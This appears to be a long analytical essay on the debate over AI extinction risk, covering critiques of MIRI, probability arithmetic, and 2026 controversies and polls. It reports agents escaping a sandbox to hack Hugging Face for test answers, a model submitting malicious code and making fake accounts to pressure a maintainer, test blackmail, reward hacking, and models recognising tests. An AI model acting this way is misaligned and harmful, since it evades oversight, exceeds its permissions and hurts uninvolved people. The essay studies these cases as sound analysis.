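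The comparison is only partly fair. People have a lot of experience with coworkers, hardly any of whom have turned out to be poisoners, but nobody has such experience with superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues also write that the book's theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch today's AI plotting to kill everyone. But MIRI's researchers expect a system to behave well while it has no chance of seizing power. Today's good behaviour is therefore not a failed prediction, but critics have more reason to complain that good behaviour can never count against the theory.

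The book's online supplement does offer evidence about real systems, including cases where models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human behaviours, which point to human motives rather than alien ones. But a system trained on human writing will nearly always misbehave in ways that some human has thought of. If blackmail, cheating and antisemitism all count as evidence of human motives, it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence of alien ones. That makes the claim that these systems have human drives as hard to refute as the theory it is meant to replace.

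Their criticism of the evolution analogy is more specific. Evolution could shape human desires only through genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life. Training directly adjusts every connection in an AI system, so Barnett and colleagues think it resembles upbringing more than evolution. For example, a child raised in a society where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

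A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that engineers do not choose each of those connections. They choose a scoring rule and an adjustment procedure, both simple enough to fit in DNA, and then see what comes out. This is a good reply to the claim that training gives engineers fine control. It does not show that the results will be as hard to predict as evolution's were, and neither analogy can settle that question.

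Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book's method is "more theology than science". They mean that it offers untestable theories about ultrapowerful beings, supports them with parables and long chains of reasoning, and leads to a final choice between salvation and ruin. Unlike Cade Metz, they give readers the reasons for their label, and they warn that it would be unfair simply to call Yudkowsky and Soares religious leaders.

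Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind AI Snake Oil, offered a detailed alternative, which the Mechanize essay mostly lacks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and the slow process of organisations changing how they work. They expect the last stage to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people can control AI without solving alignment completely, by limiting what a system may do, monitoring it and keeping other defences in place.

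This view is easier to test than MIRI's. It would be seriously weakened if companies and governments quickly handed important decisions to AI with little supervision, or if ordinary security measures kept failing. Impressive test scores would weaken it less, because they measure what AI can do and are little help in predicting how fast people will give it power.

### The argument and its arithmetic

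Put together, the criticism runs like this:

1. The forecast of extinction depends on a long series of steps, and nobody has tested the later ones.
2. Its defenders support those steps mainly with analogies, such as evolution, instead of data.
3. The theory predicts nothing before the catastrophe that could show it to be wrong.
4. The same style of reasoning has misled its best-known practitioner before.
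5. So nobody should be nearly certain of the conclusion, or base drastic policies on it.

Critics often support the first point by multiplying probabilities. If a forecast needs five steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 percent. An argument can therefore seem convincing at every step and still probably be wrong.

The multiplication is correct if the steps are independent, or if each 80 percent is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Otherwise the result can be badly wrong. Suppose MIRI's general picture of how minds work has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each step has a 98 percent chance, and if it is wrong, each has a 62 percent chance. The average for every step is still 80 percent. But the chance of all five is about 90 percent in the first case and 9 percent in the second, which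 averages to 50 percent instead of 33.

Correlation can also lower the chance that all five steps hold. If each step fails in a different fifth of all possible cases, one of them always fails, and the chance that all five hold is zero. When each step has an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold can be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, depending on how the steps are connected.

The total is higher if a superintelligence could defeat humanity in more than one way. Suppose the first two steps are that someone builds a superintelligence and that it has the wrong goals, and the last three describe one way it might defeat humanity. The first two together have a 64 percent chance, and the last three have a 51 percent chance if the first two happen. If a second, independent way also has a 51 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent, which brings the total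 to 49 percent. Adding more ways could never raise the total above 64 percent, because they all depend on the first two steps.

A defender of MIRI's position can therefore fairly reject the 33 percent, but still needs to explain how the steps are connected and what the other routes are. The multiplication is an argument against near-certainty. Critics misread it when they use it to dismiss the whole subject, because even a 33 percent risk would be enormous.

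As Duncan complained, there is also no base rate to check the inputs against. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Unlike the 80 percent, Graunt's figure was one that anyone with the same records could check.

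### When the first failure would be fatal

MIRI's main reply is that engineers who have only one try have to rely primarily on theory, and that anyone who waits for direct evidence of the catastrophe will get it too late. A commenter on the Mechanize essay added that if an argument shows that a future system would be dangerous, pointing out that present systems are not dangerous doesn't answer it.

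This is a good reason to think ahead, but it does not make any particular theory more likely to be true. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They could not find out by trial and error, so they relied on nuclear physics, which they had already tested in laboratories. Hanson advises relying on tested theory of this kind. MIRI's researchers have no comparably tested theory of how a mind's goals change as it grows more capable.

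Barnett and colleagues also doubt that engineers will get only one try, for much the same reason as Collier. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but much too weak to conquer the world. If AI systems spend years at intermediate levels of power, people can find and fix problems during that time. They add that chatbots became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released each version, found its faults and corrected them. MIRI answers that a powerful system might hide its faults until correction is impossible. Researchers can study that possibility in existing models, so this part of the dispute need not remain purely theoretical.

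People who ask for evidence should decide in advance what they will accept. When researchers provoke deceptive behaviour in AI models in a laboratory, sceptics often say that the set-up was artificial. Sometimes they are right, but if a critic rejects laboratory results as contrived and theoretical arguments as speculation, very little could change their mind before a disaster.

### What the theory predicts before the end

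Yudkowsky has also answered that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to guess its moves. But the comparison assumes much of what critics dispute, because a chess program already has an opponent and a single aim that the opponent cannot share. People who can forecast an endpoint can also often predict part of the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth next year, for example, can calculate where it should be next month.

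MIRI's argument does imply some predictions of this kind, namely that companies will build agents because agents are useful, and that capable agents will work around obstacles and look for resources and access that nobody meant them to have. These were real predictions in 2012, when Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of AI. If AI tools had never done more than display their answers, that would have counted against the predictions.

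Predictions test a theory only against a rival that predicts something different, so they are less useful against critics who expect the same things. A critic who expects agents to cheat in ways that engineers can repair will not be surprised when they cheat. That critic's view is as hard to refute in advance as MIRI's theory, because the two disagree mainly about systems that do not exist yet.

A reader of the Mechanize essay also objected to giving MIRI credit for foreseeing that AI would exploit badly chosen rewards. In 1998, before MIRI existed, two researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it kept collecting the reward by riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. The example is a good reason to doubt that MIRI has special insight, but not to doubt the prediction itself.

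### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on a set of hacking problems and had loosened the usual safeguards to see what the models could do (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). An agent got out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. The damage known at the time was limited.

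The day after the news broke, Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, wrote about the escape in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an article in Persuasion. He pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the program to attempt advanced attacks. After escaping, the program finished the task and "dutifully reported its results" instead of going off on its own. Kaplan concluded that computers have no goals except those people give them, and that if someone ordered an AI to wipe out humanity, the fault would be ours.

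Kaplan's description of what happened is largely right, but his conclusion does not address MIRI's argument. Instrumental convergence does not require a machine to wake up and choose new goals, and an agent that breaks into another company to score well on a test is a small example of it. Kaplan repeated his view more bluntly in Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, where he called it nonsense that AI systems would "come alive" and decide to eliminate humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that this story is nonsense, so despite his nearly fifty years in AI, Kaplan is rebutting a claim they do not make.

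The experts Stokel-Walker interviewed disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist, said the agent had done what it was asked and had merely cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, answered that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. They agreed on the facts, and neither suggested that the agent had strange goals of its own.

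The incident also fits the critics' expectations well. Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, as one of the most plausible future risks. The policy researcher Stephen Casper told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI seemed not to have isolated or monitored the agent properly. Isolation and monitoring are the kind of ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, likewise blames reckless experiments, and thinks that people obsessed with winning the race to superintelligence are less careful about the damage they do. The problem with this more hopeful view is that a leading company did not apply well-known precautions, and may not apply them next time.

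A week after the Hugging Face news, something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action" by AI agents against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. One of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. According to AISI, no harm resulted.

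AISI replayed the scenario and published its investigation in October. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked separately about such an attack, the model often described it as harmful. Many of the sceptical forecasters of 2023 had expected systems trained on human data to pick up human values. This model had evidently learned what people consider harmful, but did not reliably act on it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that people often fail to live by their values too.

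How much these incidents should raise someone's confidence in MIRI's account depends on which rival account they compare it with. Suppose someone considers the two accounts equally probable, and MIRI's account made such incidents 90 percent likely by now. If the rival account is that AI only does what people tell it, and that account made the incidents 30 percent likely, the probability of MIRI's account rises from 50 to 75 percent. If the rival is that AI will misbehave in ways engineers can fix, and that account made the incidents 80 percent likely, the probability rises only to 53 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one person can reasonably treat the summer of 2026 as a turning point while another learns almost nothing from it.

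### Engineers and philosophers

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described a difference in outlook that helps to explain this in his 2022 blog series *More Is Different for AI*. People who take what he calls the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or small but likely to grow. People who take the philosophical approach start from extremely advanced systems and ask what would be true of them, using thought experiments that may sound like science fiction.

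Each group therefore wants evidence that the other considers irrelevant. An engineer who hears that a superintelligence would resist correction asks which system has done so and how often. A philosopher who hears that millions of people use chatbots safely every day asks why a system that could overpower its makers would also be safe. After the Hugging Face incident, the engineer wants to know which safeguard failed, while the philosopher asks why the agent was looking for a way out.

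Steinhardt came to the subject as an engineer, but he thought most machine-learning researchers undervalued the philosophical approach, because AI systems often change qualitatively as they grow and someone who only extends present trends will miss those changes. He also thought experimental findings carry over to larger systems surprisingly often, which is a reason for philosophers to pay more attention to experiments.

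If he is right on both counts, the most useful evidence would come from tracking the same misbehaviour across increasingly capable models. Barnett and colleagues would expect it to become less common as engineers find and correct it. MIRI's researchers would also expect a decline, but partly because the models get better at recognising tests. AISI's replay was a small version of this experiment, and its results are consistent with both views. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

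## The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned on X that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Rationalists had long given similar warnings, but Coxon had helped build the systems, and senior people at Anthropic said he was right. Within a week, President Trump had called the danger a hoax, and commentators on the left and right were offering opposite theories about who would benefit from the warning.

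### The thread and the response inside the companies

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text. He wrote that he had done this for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, that neither company was "acting responsibly", and that both were "gambling with our lives". The blogger paddo (2026) goes through the rest of the seven posts in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, and that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but expect nobody else to act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. He thought that a private company should not make such a decision alone, and that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

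Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the work fake.

Most of this is testimony about what people in the companies believe and how they behave. Coxon also gave a reason to share their fear, that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", but he could not fit an argument like MIRI's into seven short posts. Critics could hardly rebut premises he had not set out. They also had a better excuse than usual for asking about him, since how far to trust testimony depends on who gives it.

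By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post got 6 million. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so far fewer than 169 million people saw Coxon's post, but the two view counts can still be compared.

paddo thinks the thread spread because people still employed at the companies confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half. Besides putting the chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two days later his reply had 40 million views, compared with 24 million for the post it answered, according to the counts in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Two other Anthropic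 researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert offers another explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He compares earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground, and says the ground had dried out by September because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and AI had made breakthroughs in mathematics. The two explanations are compatible, but the confirmations and the summer's events came too close together to tell how much each contributed.

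Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 12 September with a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea of pacing. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

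Coxon and Amodei agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving AI, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That may be too harsh, since a chief executive who publicly acknowledges the danger makes it harder to oppose regulation later, but Amodei kept most of the policy Coxon had resigned over.

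### "Hoax" and "psyop"

Trump answered on 14 September in posts on Truth Social. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him as calling the idea that AI might take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX". He called the campaign against AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That afternoon he phoned Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, during Huang's onstage interview and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

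Trump's "hoax" is a familiar label, and *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that he put fear of AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. His remark about China does give a reason, but it concerns whether America should slow down, not whether AI is dangerous. He also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which seems inconsistent with calling the danger a hoax.

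His adviser David Sacks, who also co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*, had earlier described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's thread spread, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", or psychological operation, timed for the election season and meant partly to counter the growing threat from open-source AI. These replies are about who was raising the alarm and why. If true, they would explain why the public heard so much about the danger in September, but they would not show that the danger wasn't real.

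### What Coxon's critics found

Other critics looked into Coxon himself. Two days after the thread, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story "just got a lot more complicated". Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, gave the fullest account. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says he first took the story at face value, then decided that a "long-time AGI doomer" had entered the industry and picked his moment to go public, with help from his network.

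The claims about Coxon vary a good deal in how well anyone has established them.

| Claim | Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| He was at Anthropic only briefly | Strong: reports range from six weeks to four months | He knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic |
| He gave the story to a newspaper in advance | Strong: the *Wall Street Journal* quoted him 18 minutes before he posted | He planned the publicity |
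| Campaigners helped to spread it | Suggestive: three AI-policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes | He had sympathetic contacts |
| He was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", in 2021 | Goertzel states it as fact | He was interested in political change before he trained language models |
| A foundation close to effective altruism gave him $20,159 in 2022 | Weak: one research group's reading of the foundation's filings | He had ties to the movement |
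| The movement placed him in the industry | None beyond its general career advice | He was acting for others |

Coxon probably spent less than four months at Anthropic. paddo gives that figure but also reports that Coxon joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Some coverage overstated his time there. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts his time "at the lab" at three years, but according to the article he split those years between two companies.

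Goertzel himself calls the exact size of the award "online gossip", since the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He claims the movement placed Coxon in the industry, and his evidence is that 80,000 Hours, its careers organisation, has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. But anyone can follow that advice without being instructed to. Lambert, who doubts that AI will cause extinction, thinks Coxon acted in good faith and probably asked AI-safety groups to share his posts. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and considers it normal practice. It was unusual only in its success, which he thinks nobody expected, including Coxon.

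Goertzel has a point about what the resignation proves. Many people heard a story about an engineer who saw something frightening at work and left. If Coxon already feared AI in 2021, he might have resigned whatever he found, so his fear is weaker evidence about what he later saw. But his testimony about his colleagues does not depend on when he became afraid, and several of them confirmed it.

Money is also a poor explanation of Coxon's behaviour. Even if the reported award is real, it was small and came four years earlier, and he left Anthropic before his first shares vested. Scott Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that he is technically able. Goertzel has engaged with the case for AI risk elsewhere, criticising it at length. In this essay he gives a recognisable account of instrumental convergence, but he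 writes mostly about Coxon's friends.

### Tyler Johnston's analysis of the backlash

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, asked the same question about the critics that they had asked about people who warn about AI. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and to identify dozens of accounts attacking those people. Johnston then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and counted how often each appeared.

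Four of the nine show how mixed the attacks were. Calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" is a label. Linking AI safety to the "woke left" gives conservatives a reason to distrust the source. Attacks on METR, the testing group, could be about its associates or the quality of its work. The fourth, that existing liability laws can do the job of new regulation, is a policy argument that someone could make after reading everything MIRI has published.

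All nine were long-standing, and all rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributes the attacks on METR more to Amodei's essay, which came out four days later. The most active accounts included the White House, the *All-In* podcast, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future, which has ties to the industry. Some heavy posters had no known industry ties, and a few were left-wing writers who dismiss the fears as industry hype. Johnston concludes that the charge of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

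The analysis is good evidence that people with a financial interest in unregulated AI took part in the backlash, but much weaker evidence that they organised it or produced most of it. Johnston chose accounts because they were attacking AI safety, so the sample cannot show what share of all the criticism came from them. If some accounts were chosen for their September posts, that choice also partly explains the September rise. People who post about AI for a living would be expected to post more after a big news story, whether or not they coordinate. Counting posts by AI-safety accounts in the same weeks would have given a useful comparison, since those surely rose too.

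Johnston is not neutral either, since he belongs to the side under attack as founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety commitments. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to publicise warnings about AI and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. Soon afterwards, Tani (2026) reported one example in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*: a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI-safety movement was paying for coverage of AI.

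### Two stories about motive

By October the public had two explanations of the warnings to choose from.

In the first, AI companies spread fear because it pays. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that when insiders say their products could end humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry imposed the extinction story on the public.

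In the second, activists spread fear to hamper the companies. That is Sacks's theory, and the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published a long version of it at the end of October. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, working through political committees, foundations, research groups and advocacy organisations.

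The stories contradict each other about who benefits. If talk of extinction sells AI, activists who want to cripple the industry are helping it. If such talk leads to crippling regulation, executives who join in are damaging their own companies. Trump raised this problem in a post asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticise their business sense, but his question is also a good objection to the idea that they were motivated by money.

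A critic can combine the two stories by supposing that the biggest companies welcome rules that hurt their smaller rivals more than themselves. Some of the accounts Johnston studied made this charge, accusing people who warn about AI of entrenching OpenAI and Anthropic. Either way, the critic explains the motive for the warning but doesn't ask whether it is correct, and both stories would work equally well however dangerous AI is.

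### Alexander's three answers

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in October, Alexander rejects three versions of the first story as "clearly false". In these versions, the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from nearer harms, or seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to shut out competitors.

Alexander first answers that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of researchers, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Bengio began doing the same that year. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he is not worried. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak freely, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who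 risked $2 million in shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement.

This refutes the claim that the industry invented the fear. It does not show that executives are sincere when they express it. The former employees on the list are weaker evidence against the story about activists, because some of them belong to the movement accused in that story.

Alexander's second answer is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. The transcript runs to 62 pages. Amodei did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he hoped the organisations building AI could cooperate on safety, because he feared an arms race.

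Amodei's early record is close to conclusive evidence of his sincerity, because he would not have invented a fear in 2013 to sell a chatbot in 2026. But a sincere belief can still become profitable, and his early record doesn't show how he now chooses what to publicise. In one of Alexander's examples, an adviser whom Amodei hired in 2017 proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. By the adviser's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. The example supports Amodei's sincerity, but it also helps the other side, because it suggests that a leader of the same company saw the issue commercially. Critics on the right could also use the 2013 debate as evidence that people from Yudkowsky's circle went on to run the industry.

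The third answer is that these plots, if real, "would be incredibly dumb". A company that tells the public its product might kill them invites the government to restrict or ban it. Events after Coxon's resignation mostly support this. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and in one poll nearly half of Americans favoured a pause. Still, a plan that turns out badly may have looked clever beforehand. The argument is also stronger against the advertising theory than against regulatory capture, because a company already ahead might gain from a slowdown if its rivals have to slow down too.

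### The best case for suspecting the companies

A critic can argue that warnings about AI help the companies building it without alleging a plot, because executives could fully believe the warnings and still notice that they help. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and investors may pay more for a company whose products seem powerful enough to threaten civilisation. Jacobin observes that years of such talk have not hurt business.

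Their proposed remedy deserves more suspicion than their warning. Amodei's essay left Anthropic to set its own pace, with outside evaluators watching. Regulations based on the idea that only a few careful companies can handle powerful AI would benefit those companies and hurt anyone who publishes models for free. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance between Baptists, who sincerely supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers, who supported the bans and profited from them.

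The bootleggers' profits are a good reason to read a Sunday trading law closely, but they aren't evidence about whether alcohol is harmful. Similarly, the companies' interests are a reason to look hard at any policy they propose, and to prefer evidence about AI from people who don't own shares in those companies. Those interests don't make MIRI's forecast any more or less likely to be right. They also don't explain Coxon's actions very well, since he told the public that his employer was irresponsible and suggested a ban on improving its main product.

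Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who agreed with Coxon, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once Anthropic's sale of shares had brought in billions. The question is about his sincerity, not about AI, but it is fair to ask someone who offers his willingness to lose money as evidence.

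### Polls after 8 September

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the following weeks. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a Politico poll that ran from 13 to 15 September, so Trump's posts appeared in the middle of it. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) covers a poll for the *Economist*. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from early October.

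| Source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate, including 17% "almost certain" |
| YouGov | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious" to 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
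| Scripps News | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast |

The headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates Politico's figures. The 63 percent includes the 26 percent of respondents who called the risk "moderate", and only 37 percent of respondents chose "significant" or "almost certain".

Coxon can't be credited with the difference between the 63 percent and the 53 percent who told Yahoo News' pollsters in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity. A moderate risk is not the same as a likely outcome, so the two questions would have produced different figures even if nobody had changed their mind. Quinnipiac did repeat a question from March, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share who said more harm was little changed at 53 percent. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about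 AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44. The rise among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years.

There is better evidence that people were thinking about AI more. Johnston cites the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had in the previous year.

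The public also judged the warnings more kindly than many commentators did. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing. Yet Quinnipiac found 74 percent had little or no trust in those leaders. These findings are compatible, because someone can accept that a warning is honest without wanting the person who gives it to be in charge.

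Most people also did not want to halt AI development, as MIRI does. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans would rather slow it than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four policies, 47 percent chose slowing down, while 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. More of its respondents feared people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

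### Attention and engagement

Politicians responded quickly, mostly with statements. Sanders, who was already drafting a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence when Coxon resigned, said he would introduce it soon. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the thread "scary as hell". After the Politico poll, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen demanded "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime", as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports. The White House, by contrast, reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". A month after the thread, a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough.

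Coxon won attention. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thought the message was old but the public was finally frightened enough to believe it. SmarterArticles describes a more ordinary reaction, in which someone reads that AI may kill everyone, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within an hour asks a chatbot to draft an email.

Fewer people engaged with the argument. One was the journalist Emily Forlini (2026), who complained on practical grounds that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling people what to do. He had mentioned a temporary ban, but an ordinary reader cannot impose one.

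Lambert examined the premises most closely, in a reply published two days after the thread. He disputes the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI until people can no longer control its progress. He first sets out the reasoning that progress is fast, that it already depends on AI tools, and that those tools are better than people at some tasks, so they will eventually become better at everything that matters. Lambert answers that people still have to build the models and decide how to divide a company's resources, and that these bottlenecks will persist. He adds that today's AI is very uneven, brilliant at mathematics and programming but poor at intuition and creativity. He expects AI to speed up research by less than its builders believe, and calls this "lossy self-improvement".

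This is an objection to premise 1 of MIRI's argument, and it resembles Clara Collier's doubts about a fast takeoff. It is a reason to expect slower progress and more time to correct mistakes. It does not by itself justify Lambert's further view that extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, because slow progress can still end in a system that people cannot control.

Lambert's reply is also partly about who is making the argument. He writes that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. But he admits that many of them foresaw AI's rise better than he did, and he defends Coxon against the people who were searching his account for something to discredit him.

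## The exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

Twelve days after Coxon resigned, Scott Alexander told the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker on X that he had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his views in a public debate. Pinker declined the debate but answered in writing, first with a short letter and then with a 52-minute essay. He had been giving reasons for his doubts since 2018. Some of those reasons dispute premises that Alexander and MIRI hold, while others dispute claims that neither makes.

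### Pinker's doubts, 2018 to 2023

Pinker set out his scepticism in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book arguing that reason and science have made human life better. He wrote that people confuse intelligence with a wish for power, and that the best-known doomsday stories contradict themselves. In one of them, an AI told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth, including people, as raw material. He argued that the story assumes engineers brilliant enough to build such a machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can conquer the world but can't understand a simple instruction.

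The point about testing disputes a premise of the argument for AI risk, and several of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed made it too. The point about misunderstanding doesn't address the argument made by MIRI's researchers, who expect a superintelligence to understand exactly what its makers wanted and to pursue something else anyway.

Pinker also worried that fear of AI wastes resources and that repeated warnings have "cumulative psychological effects". The blog post *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) replied that the point about resources begs the question, since spending on AI safety is wasteful only if the risk isn't serious. The charge that the 2023 warnings were a distraction also depended on the assumption that the risk wasn't serious.

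People who worried about existential risk disagreed about how to treat Pinker. Émile Torres, later a critic of the movement, attacked *Enlightenment Now* in *Salon* and urged readers to search it for "perhaps intentionally concealed" errors. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) quotes the passage. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* admired Torres's work on the chapter but found it too uncharitable for the public, and suggested inviting Pinker onto a podcast because he was "(mostly) on our side".

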